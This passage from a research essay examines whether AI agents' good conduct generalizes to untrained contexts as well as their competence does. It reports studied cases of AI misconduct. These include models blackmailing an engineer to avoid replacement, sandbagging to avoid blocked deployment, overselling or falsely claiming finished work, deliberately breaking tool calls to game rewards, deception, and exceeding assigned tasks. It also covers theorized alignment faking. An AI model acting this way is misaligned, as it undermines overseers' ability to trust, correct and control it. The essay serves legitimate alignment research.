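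The tasks were also far shorter than the two-hundred-step billing repair. SynthAPI limited attempts to 32 steps, or 50 in its AppWorld tests. Xi and colleagues allowed 20 exchanges in their tests. *Agent-World*'s training tasks averaged just over 20 turns, and some took more than 40.

*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing long work. It takes existing tasks and adds work that the agent has to complete first. Success fell in all 18 comparisons of models and benchmarks. On one set of office tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell from 86.7 to 28.6 percent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 82.9 to 5.7 percent.

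Accumulated errors alone could explain a drop this large, without any special weakness at combining things. If its failures were independent, an agent that succeeds at 86.7 percent of ordinary tasks would complete nine in a row about 28 percent of the time. The drop still matters to a customer who needs the whole job done. Training on harder tasks can help. In all nine comparisons, models trained by SFT on attempts at the harder tasks did better than models trained on the original tasks.

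Xu and colleagues add related secondary goals to some of their requests, but none of the tests above includes two separate requests that conflict, as the billing agent's do.

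## Does good conduct carry over to untrained combinations as competence does?

An agent loses its reward when it fails a task, but an agent with the wrong goal can earn full reward as long as that goal leads to the same actions as the right one. The difference appears only in a context that separates two things that always went together in training, and the agent may already be deployed by then.

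So there is reason to expect conduct to carry over less well than competence, though the experimental results so far are mixed. An agent's conduct can go wrong even after training on a hundred thousand varied levels of a game, but good conduct learned in ordinary chat can carry over to situations that look nothing like chat.

### The coin and the wall

The standard example is a game-playing agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the wall at that end. They call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent in a new setting acts capably, as if optimizing some other reward *R′*, but earns little of the reward *R* it trained on.

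To tell this apart from plain incompetence, they compare two probabilities for the path an agent takes:

P(path | agent) = sum over rewards *R* of P(path | *R*) × prior(*R*)

P(path | device) = sum over policies *d* of P(path | *d*) × prior(*d*)

The "agent" line averages over agents that pursue various rewards, and the "device" line averages over policies that have not been optimized for anything. The agent has misgeneralized if its reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the "agent" line than under the "device" line. For example, a policy that moves in one of four directions at random has about one chance in a million of taking a particular ten-step route to the wall. An agent optimized to reach the wall may take that route nearly every time, so taking it is evidence that a policy has a goal.

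Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for an agent to keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not afterwards. The first condition means that adding environments may not solve the problem. An agent trained on a small suite may flounder in new levels, but one trained on a larger suite that varies everything except the coin's position can run skilfully to the wrong place.

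*CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 generated levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A crude policy that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent, because a coin often lies on the way. The remaining 3.63 points may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A developer who concluded from the 59 percent that the agent had mostly learned to fetch coins would have been wrong.

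When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. In a replication of the game reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These results support the reply to the coverage argument, since the agent didn't need to practise with coins in every position.

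However, the researchers knew which factor to vary, and results in other games were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, long after location had become an imperfect guide. In another maze, the target was a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89 percent of the trials that counted. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to call either choice a mistake.

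A proxy can also be a useful step towards the real goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game that rewarded opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, but outnumbered chests two to one in the test. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

These agents learned everything from their games. A language model is trained on text about fraud, honesty and office politics before its training in environments begins, so it probably already has the concept of good conduct. But it may not act on that concept in an unfamiliar context.

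### Teaching reasons

Anthropic found that its models' good conduct did not always carry over to untrained combinations. In tests set in fictional companies, Claude 4 models that learned they would be replaced sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. Models from other companies did similar things. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and what it changed.

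Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model misbehaved mainly because this training hadn't taught it how to behave as an agent, so it fell back on habits from pretraining. On this account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues as an AI in such a story might. They also considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded misconduct, but concluded that this wasn't the main problem.

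Some evidence supports this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, perhaps because its safety training was tied partly to the Claude character. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't written to match the tests. Further reinforcement learning improved conduct too, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had caused the problem. But these improvements don't establish what caused the misconduct, since stories about admirable AIs might improve a model's conduct whatever the cause.

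To fix the problem, the team first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests. Each was a honeypot, a situation that tempts the model to misbehave. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant resisted. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three honeypot tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount | Misconduct |
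|---|---|---|
| none of these | – | 22% |
| near-copies of the tests, assistant resists | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| near-copies, assistant resists and explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| the same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The 15 percent figure is surprising because every transcript showed an assistant declining a temptation very similar to the ones in the tests, yet misconduct fell by only a third. To get the better answers, the researchers generated transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed them before training. The assistant still declined the temptation in these transcripts, but it gave its ethical reasons, whereas earlier it had often just ignored the temptation.

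In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asks the assistant what to do, so the AI itself faces no temptation. The assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Training on this data worked as well on the honeypots as training on the largest set of near-copies, with one twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment.

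Chat training can therefore improve conduct in agentic work, so the format of the old safety data can't have been the whole problem. The quality of the answers also mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training on the advice data.

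Production models show the same contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on near-copies of the blackmail test and reached a blackmail rate near zero. In situations very different from those near-copies, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which never trained on them. The training had improved the test score more than the conduct the test was meant to measure.

Anthropic also taught its models the constitution through documents that resemble pretraining text. In one experiment, these documents and stories about good AIs together cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a small model, the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. However, the models did not fully apply what they had learned about Claude to themselves. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself.

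In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took chat environments with harmful requests and kept the user's message the same, but added descriptions of tools that were no use for the request and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Models that trained on a mixture including these environments improved faster on the honeypots, although none of the environments required any agentic work. The researchers call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results. The more modest description seems right, but the change was very easy to make.

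The researchers write that they "obviously can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario". Their method relies on generalization, and they list what the results leave open. The tests cover a few kinds of misconduct, so Opus 4.5's score of zero on them doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models. Nobody fully understands why documents work better than chat for teaching the constitution. The researchers believe the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, and Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose a catastrophic action.

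### Identical examples, different values

The hypothesis behind the advice data is that examples of good conduct don't determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two copies of a small language model on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things.

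The two copies then generalized differently. The first preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. This directly demonstrates the third premise of the coverage argument, that training can leave behaviour in other contexts undetermined. It also demonstrates a remedy, because the developers chose how each copy would generalize.

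In model spec midtraining, a developer takes a pretrained model and trains it on documents about its specification, which describes how the model should behave, before training it on examples of good conduct. Li and colleagues tried this on two models with 32 billion parameters. The examples were simple one-question chats, but in the tests the model was in charge of a company's email, could discover that it might be replaced, and had an opportunity to do harm. Training on both documents and examples cut misconduct from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. With examples alone, even when they included written reasoning about the specification, misconduct was 48 percent in the first model and 14 percent in the second.

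These results support the view that principles generalize where examples do not, but Li and colleagues also found evidence that complicates it. One model trained without the documents showed almost no misconduct after training on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning. Enough good examples could therefore close the gap, at least on a test that had become too easy to show any further difference.

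Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with reasons, and the rules with many subrules. Adding either reasons or subrules improved conduct, but reasons were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In one model, the rate of this failure fell from 20 percent with the rules alone to 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons. Covering more cases and explaining the principle are therefore complementary, though an explanation seems to make it harder for a model to interpret the rules conveniently.

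A deeper objection is that all these tests involve misconduct that people can recognize. Jan Leike, who helped write *Teaching Claude Why*, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Rewriting an answer to fit a principle works when a person or a model can tell which answer fits. When no one can check the work, it is much harder to know whether the principle has carried over.

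### Being graded as a factor

Every training environment has a verifier, so "do what is right" and "do what the verifier rewards" coincide in training, much as the coin and the wall did. A developer can't separate the two rules by varying the tools, codebases and goals, however widely.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for signs of this in OpenAI's o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed only at capability. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. In tests of the model's conduct, a kind of environment it had not trained on, the share of attempts in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Reasoning about graders in general also rose in tests of capability. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this, because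 metagaming increased even where the length hardly changed.

Later alignment training had uneven effects. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In a test where a high score would stop the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misconduct, which here meant deliberately poor answers, rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

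It is normal for a capable worker to wonder how their work will be judged, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept that when a model does this, which is called metagaming, it isn't harmful in itself. They worry about how it affects generalization. A model that behaves well because it expects monitoring will behave well only where it expects monitoring. If a developer adds an environment in which the model guesses wrongly about the grader, the model may learn to act on better motives, or it may just learn to guess better. Such reasoning is rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about one in 10,000 of its sampled internal coding conversations and three in 10,000 sampled ChatGPT replies.

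One proposal for closing the conduct gap is to broaden the training set until it includes the decisions that matter most. Developers would write scenarios about evading human control, using sudden power or rethinking one's goals, and vary the irrelevant details so that the model learns what the cases have in common. The coin experiment suggests that this could work, and that these scenarios might need to make up only a small share of training.

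Such scenarios are strange, and a model can learn that strange, high-stakes situations are tests. OpenAI notes that awareness of being tested had already affected the results of conduct tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two production models trained on Anthropic's near-copies. The near-copies may have contributed, but this alone doesn't show that they did. Another drawback of the near-copies is easier to establish. Kutasov and colleagues warn that once a developer trains on scenarios like its tests, a good score is much weaker evidence of good conduct in general.

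Supporters of broader training can answer that the scenarios needn't be strange. The advice data describe users with believable problems, and adding unused tools made ordinary requests look more like agent work. A developer could also keep one family of scenarios out of training, as Anthropic did with the blackmail tests for its later models. The model might still recognize those scenarios, too.

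### Long work and new goals

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that adding long jobs to a training suite could be harmful, whereas the arguments so far assume that a wider suite is at worst unhelpful. Agents need practice at long jobs to become good at them, but that practice may be just the kind of training that produces bad goals.

His argument has four steps. First, companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on tasks that influence the world over a long time, such as running a business, and those tasks reward gaining resources and power. Second, enough of this training produces a coherent agent with its own long-term goals, whereas lighter training mostly draws out a character the model already had from pretraining. Third, most such agents would have reason to fake good conduct during training so that they keep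 their goals until deployment. Fourth, once an agent is faking, rewards no longer shape its goals, so they can be, or become, almost anything.

At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that this would be catastrophic, the highest of the three dangers he considered. Two years later he still found it the most worrying, but he thought developers had hardly encountered it yet because they had done little training on long-term goals in the real world. He considered most current models pretty well aligned.

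A reply on the Alignment Forum accepts that selecting agents for long tasks will make them more like optimizers, but questions whether the effect will be large enough to make them ruthless. Pretraining on human writing gives models many decent characters to start from, and developers can add help from earlier well-behaved models, training against bad characters, and monitoring of what models think and write. On this view, the fact that today's models don't behave like ruthless optimizers is evidence against the older theory.

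Hubinger would answer that the evidence comes from the easy period. The bad characters seen so far write down their intentions and behave like fictional villains, so people can find them and train them away. A more capable model could adopt a different character, based on its own prediction of how a real superintelligence would act, and hide it better. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since good behaviour today is weak evidence for or against it.

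The o3 study offers a limited check on the second step. Heavy reinforcement learning made the model think more about oversight, but OpenAI found no sign of a villainous character in its reasoning, and in the test examined most closely, misconduct was about as common at the end of training as at the start. The training was for general capability rather than for running companies over long periods, so Hubinger's prediction remains largely untested. If he is right, the order of training matters a great deal, because rewarding good conduct could shape an agent during its early long jobs but would teach it little once it had begun to fake that conduct.

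### Graded tasks and everyday work

A more hopeful reading of the misconduct found in tests is that models learn two ways of working. They may pursue the score by any means available when the work looks like a graded exercise, with a fixed task, an automatic score and no user, but mostly just help when talking with a person who wants help. An agent that cheated whenever it could would be nearly useless for everyday programming, and a great many people find these agents useful. If models do work in these two ways, their bad behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary use.

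Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives reason to doubt that good conduct carries over as competence does. It reports that current models oversell their work, leave out problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work other than straightforward software engineering, and where a program can't easily check the result. Outright cheating is quite common on very difficult tasks in long-running harnesses. The post describes one heavy user's experience, so it doesn't show how often other people encounter these problems.

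The two accounts are compatible if the form of the work is what matters. Someone who talks to the billing agent every few minutes will correct it as it goes. But if a harness tells the same agent to continue until every test passes, and nobody checks on it all night, the company has recreated a training environment. The agent may then do what earned rewards in training, even if the codebase is unfamiliar.

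If that is right, a context's distance from the training suite is a poor guide to how well an agent will behave in it. Some of the worst behaviour may occur where deployment most resembles capability training, because agents learned the wrong behaviour in those contexts. Covering more contexts with the same verifiers would then make conduct worse.

### More goal-directed, or just less reliable?

The fourth premise of the coverage argument requires that agents capably pursue a harmful goal in untrained contexts, not just that they behave badly there. Much of the behaviour Redwood Research describes could equally be sloppiness or habit.

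One way to tell them apart is to change what the agent knows and see whether its behaviour adapts. If the billing agent tends to weaken tests that it can't pass, we could tell it that nobody will run the tests but an auditor will read the repair. An agent that weakens tests out of habit will probably do it anyway, while one that is after a good verdict will leave the tests alone and work on impressing the auditor. A habit does limited damage because it doesn't lead the agent to find another method when the first is blocked.

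By this standard, some of the misconduct in tests looks goal-directed. In the blackmail scenario, a model quoted by Kutasov and colleagues reasoned that its task was to serve American interests, that it could not do so if it was shut down, and that it therefore needed leverage over the engineer. OpenAI ran two versions of its test about high scores. As training went on, o3 talked more about being evaluated in the version where a high score would stop deployment, but not in the version where a low score would stop it, so that the model had no reason to answer badly.

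But in the blackmail scenario the goal came from the system prompt, not the unfamiliar setting. The model seems to have lost the restraint it showed in chat, while its ability to plan towards a stated goal carried over intact. This loss of reliable conduct is a lesser failure than a strange context giving a model a lasting harmful goal of its own.

The most prominent recent case raises the same question. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company had described the model as state of the art in software engineering, computer use and several other fields. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the cancellation by saying that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had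 been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

Conduct had clearly lagged behind competence there, although the tests caught the problem in time. It is unclear from these accounts whether untrained contexts contributed. A model that goes beyond its task could be pursuing some further aim, or it could be overeager because training rewarded it for finishing things.

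An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would keep an agent's goal and its temptation to misbehave the same, make the tools, instructions and codebase less familiar one at a time, and count ordinary mistakes separately from effective misconduct. If unfamiliarity only makes agents less reliable, mistakes should increase and attempts at misconduct should become clumsier. It would be worrying if misconduct became more frequent but stayed just as skilful.

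## Can training suites keep up with deployment?

Developers keep adding to their training suites, so a combination missing this year may be covered next year. Whether this narrows the gap between training and deployment depends on what they add and how quickly the work customers give agents changes.

### Environments written by models

Building environments by hand is expensive. Barber and Denain report prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and around $20,000 for a replica of a website. Language models can now do most of this work for a few cents per task.

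*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing collections of tasks. A model picks out tasks that seem to take place in a system with changeable data, such as an airline's booking system, and infers what that system is like. It plans the system's data, rules and tools, and writes them as a program. A second model calls the tools a hundred times without seeing the code, sometimes making deliberate mistakes such as trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. A third model, which can see the code, judges whether each result was right. Song and colleagues discard the system if fewer than 85 percent of the calls pass. For each system they keep, a model fills in a starting database, writes tasks that fit the data, and writes short checks on the final state. An agent's reward is the share of checks that pass.

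The whole suite of 191 systems and about 7,000 tasks costs about $640, at an average of $1.02 per system and 6 cents per task.

*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from even less, a list of 100 popular domains. A model uses the list to invent 1,000 apps and ten tasks for each, then writes the databases, tools and checks. If a piece of code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. Each app costs about 57 cents, including its tasks.

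Some developers also have a strong model try to solve each task. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of these methods, gives the example of Endless Terminals, whose developers allow 16 attempts per task and discard the tasks that the model never solves. This filter removes about half of the tasks that got as far as running. It removes impossible tasks, but also possible ones that are too hard for the solver, so the suite ends up with few tasks that the best available model can't already do.

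Many faults survive the filtering, as in the TMAX collection. Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 of their apps. One found bugs in 74 apps and the other in 83, and they judged 14 and 11.5 percent of the tasks to be blocked, meaning that a fault prevented their completion. The same models judged 57 and 47 percent of the tasks in Song and colleagues' suite to be blocked. That comparison comes from a rival team, but a system could plausibly pass tests of its individual tools and still lack something its tasks require. Blocked tasks are bad for conduct as well as competence, because when a task can't be completed honestly, only attempts that fool the verifier can earn a reward.

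A task that is cheap to write can still be expensive to train on. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells environments, that developers spend around $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that mass-produced tasks give weaker reward signals and are less diverse. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if its estimate is even roughly right, writing a task accounts for only a small part of its total cost.

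### What a generator leaves out

A thousand generated apps can all have the same gaps, because the model wrote them all to the same instructions. Wang and colleagues told it to assume that the agent was already logged in and to create only tools that some task needed. They left out web browsing and situations in which the agent should refuse. These are reasonable choices for teaching tool use, but they remove much of what would test an agent's conduct. An app has about 35 tools and a typical task uses six, so the agent has tools it doesn't need. But every tool serves some user's legitimate request, and the agent gets no practice at leaving alone a tool that nobody authorized it to use.

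The omission may already have made one model more prone to hallucination. Training on these apps raised the 8-billion-parameter model's overall score on a tool-use benchmark from 53.8 to 65.9, but its score for resisting hallucination fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think this is because their reward always encouraged tool use and penalized refusals. The evidence is weak, because the hallucination scores of the smaller and larger models hardly changed.

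Song and colleagues report something similar. After supervised fine-tuning, their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 32 to 47 percent on ordinary tasks but did no better on tasks that lacked a necessary tool. They attribute this to the absence of such cases in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 20 to 24 percent on those tasks after the same training. They also acknowledge that a model's representation of a business may differ from real systems, and that their simulations have no slow connections or network faults.

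Using several models as generators may still leave many of the same gaps. Wang and colleagues ran their method with three models, and the apps were about equally varied each time (the average distance between apps was 0.34, 0.31 and 0.35). They conclude that the variety comes more from the method than from the model. If so, the method probably determines many of the omissions too. But they measured how much apps from the same generator differ, so their results don't show whether all three generators omit the same things.

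The problem is greater when one model does several jobs. In *Agent-World*, the same model finds material for environments, writes the tasks, code and scoring rules, and later diagnoses where the trained agent is weak. The next round of tasks can then target those weaknesses, but only the ones the model detects. If it doesn't count sending the invoices on time as a failure, its diagnosis won't lead to more billing cases.

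These gaps may matter less for competence than they appear to. Song and colleagues trained one model on the half of their systems most similar to a benchmark and another on the least similar half. The two scored about the same, and both beat the untrained model.

### Varying the rules as well as the tasks

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers often expand the wrong thing. A developer can collect more attempts at the same tasks, write more tasks under the same rules, or create new rules. By rules, they mean which actions are available, how the system responds to them, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. They use "environment" only for this set of rules. For example, a second bug in the billing system would be a new task, but the rules would change if the system queued every change overnight, so that the agent couldn't see the effect of its repair until morning.

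Their argument is that practice under one set of rules improves results under those rules and not necessarily under others. Let *V*(*E*) be an agent's average result under rules *E*, and let *E*₀ be the rules it trained on. They measure the mismatch as

average over *E* of |*V*(*E*) − *V*(*E*₀)|

If an agent succeeds at 80 percent of tasks under its training rules, and at 50 and 60 percent under two other sets of rules that are equally common in deployment, the mismatch is 25 points. The absolute value keeps a gain under one set of rules from cancelling a loss under another.

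This position paper defines the gap clearly, but it has no experiments of its own and doesn't show that training on more sets of rules would close the gap. The best support comes from Xi and colleagues, who measured weak transfer between environments, and from Szot and colleagues, who found a benefit from extra apps.

Zhang and colleagues accept that more tasks may be enough when an agent's working conditions are stable. Even then, they suggest training on slightly altered copies of the real system, so that the agent can handle small changes after release.

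Their scheme treats constraints, such as "ask before changing customer data", as part of the task rather than part of the rules. A developer could therefore follow their advice and build thousands of systems that work in different ways without ever varying what the agent is allowed to do.

### Would better environments bring a sudden jump?

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argued against the idea that poor environments are the main thing holding agents back and that a large purchase of good ones might close much of the gap at once. He expected environment quality to matter a good deal, but not to push progress above the existing trend. AI companies had been acquiring better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, he wrote, and this was already one cause of the visible progress. Further improvements would be needed just to keep the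 trend going.

He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that models would soon build their own environments. He expected models to be able to help people build mediocre environments well before they could build good ones alone, so the benefit should arrive gradually. He also didn't think money was an obstacle. A billion dollars, which he considered a plausible budget for the leading companies, would buy a million environments at $1,000 each.

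METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of work for a human expert. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 historically. From this trend, it projected that in about three years models would complete half of all month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check.

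Progress was much faster than that. By March 2026, Greenblatt believed that public models with a good harness had a horizon of between a month and several years on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, 2026). He raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from 15 percent to a little under 30.

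His narrower claim, about environments, has held up better. He attributes his change of mind to stronger models, more computing power for pretraining, better harnesses and impressive demonstrations, and doesn't list a sudden improvement in environments. But he notes that companies can more easily train on tasks that are easy to check, and nobody outside the companies can separate that effect from the others.

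Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, starting with the reasoning models of 2024, before Greenblatt made his argument. All three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that it has little early data for the fourth measure, but this pattern would be expected if training helps most with the kinds of work it includes.

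### Learning from real use

A developer can also keep training an agent while it is deployed. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience (Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*). They have founded a company to build such agents.

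The company Cursor already does a version of this with Composer, the model in its programming tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor gives users the current version, collects billions of tokens from their interactions, converts their reactions into rewards, and updates the model. If the new version shows no serious decline on a set of tests, Cursor releases it to users. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent.

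These gains are modest, but they come from real codebases and real people. Jackson and colleagues say that the user is the hardest part of deployment to simulate. Real use also avoids a problem with simulated environments. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in one and then try out tricks to earn more reward.

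However, it does not stop a model from exploiting its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor found and corrected both problems, the second after its monitoring showed the model making fewer and fewer edits.

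A user's reaction is also a weak signal of good conduct, because it depends on what the user notices. If the billing agent repairs the fault but reads some private mail along the way, a developer who notices only the repair will keep it, and the agent will be rewarded. If the agent sends wrong invoices, the complaints may arrive weeks later and go to someone else. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as tasks get longer, but clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

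Rare contexts take time to appear. An agent that handles ten million tasks a month meets a one-in-a-million context about once in every fifteen updates, and a one-in-a-billion context about once in eight years. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Cursor's code-completion model was learning from over 400 million requests a day by 2025. At that higher volume, it would meet a one-in-a-billion context every two or three days. But Jackson and colleagues need large batches to distinguish progress from noise, and a single case hardly affects a large batch. If the case is a catastrophe, the agent also can't learn from it until the harm is done.

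Privacy also limits training on real use, because it means collecting customers' code, files and messages. A hospital or a bank may well refuse, and its contexts would then never enter the training data, although they may be among the most unusual and important. Privacy rules that remove rare activity, like those Anthropic applies to its published usage figures, would also remove the cases a developer most needs.

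Frequent updates also leave little time for safety testing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that evaluating a single model takes METR at least one to two weeks. Cursor could replace its model more than thirty times in one week.

### Keeping agents to familiar conditions

A developer can restrict deployment instead of expanding the suite. Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself. Outside those conditions, the vehicle has to stop or hand control to a person.

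The easiest factors to restrict are the ones that an agent's operator controls. Cursor built Composer 2.5 for its own programming tool, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it rivals leading models at a fraction of the price. With six factors of twenty values each, fixing the toolset and the system prompt in this way reduces the number of combinations from 64 million to 160,000, which is fewer than the number of environments in a large suite. Codebases and requests are harder to restrict because they come from customers.

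Declining unfamiliar contexts makes an agent less useful. In the earlier example of ten independent factors, each with a familiar value 95 percent of the time, an agent that declined every context with an unfamiliar value would turn away 40 percent of its work. It would still accept the billing job, because every part of that job is familiar and only the combination is new. If it also declined every untrained combination, it would have almost nothing left to do.

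A limit also works only if the system recognizes when it has reached that limit. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes had either missed the closures or failed to act on them. Recognizing a limit may be harder for an agent than for a car, because a request for this month's invoices looks ordinary until the agent connects it with the fault.

Operators can restrict actions instead of contexts, which disrupts much less work. If irreversible actions are as rare as they were in Anthropic's sample (0.8 percent of tool calls), requiring approval for each one would cause few interruptions. The billing agent could repair code freely but would need a person's approval to send the invoices. This protects the customers only if the approver knows about the fault or the agent mentions it.

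### Deployment keeps changing

Even a suite that matched deployment perfectly would soon be out of date. The number of public tools grew 35-fold in a year by AISI's count, and agents increasingly make their own. Greenblatt attributes much of agents' success on very large programming tasks to writing a set of tests and then working for a long time to pass them. These tests become part of the agent's context and serve as its verifier, but no developer has inspected them. If they omit something important, the agent may spend days improving the wrong thing. Greenblatt suggests having several models write tests independently, which should help unless the models overlook the same things.

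Agents also work with other agents. In the harness that Greenblatt built for large projects, models write instructions for other models, and he thinks they could be much better at it. An agent in such a harness gets requests from a model whose way of writing them may change with the next release. To act well, it also has to judge how much authority those requests carry. If another agent tells the billing agent to send the invoices, someone in finance may or may not have approved it.

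Tasks are also getting longer, and test suites have struggled to keep up. METR introduced an enlarged suite in January 2026, but people had been timed on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates (METR (2026)). By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's suite is for testing, but a training suite for such work faces the same difficulty, since it needs tasks that take days and verifiers that can judge the results.

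### A doubling suite and a growing number of factors

Suppose a suite starts with 200,000 environments and doubles every year. Deployment starts with six factors of ten values each, or a million combinations, and gains another ten-valued factor every year. Each new factor multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so the largest share the suite can cover falls by a factor of five each year.

The last column of the table shows something different. It applies the earlier formula for covering arrays to combinations of any four factors.

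| Year | Environments in the suite | Full combinations | Largest share covered | Environments for all four-way combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 1 million | 20% | about 119,000 |
| 1 | 400,000 | 10 million | 4% | about 128,000 |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 100 billion | 0.0064% | about 150,000 |
| 10 | 205 million | 10 quadrillion | 0.000002% | about 167,000 |

The suite is larger than four-way coverage requires from the start, and its lead keeps growing, but it falls further and further behind what covering every full combination would require. Each additional interacting factor makes the requirement roughly ten times larger, and a suite that doubles every year takes about 3.3 years to grow tenfold. The suite therefore keeps up as long as the number of factors that jointly determine the right action rises by no more than about one every three years, regardless of how many factors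 there are in total.

The comparison has the usual weaknesses of a raw count, and it also doesn't account for the possibility that a new factor may be irrelevant to most existing work. When agents start taking instructions from other agents, for example, the jobs that involve only one agent don't change, and the suite covers them as well as before.

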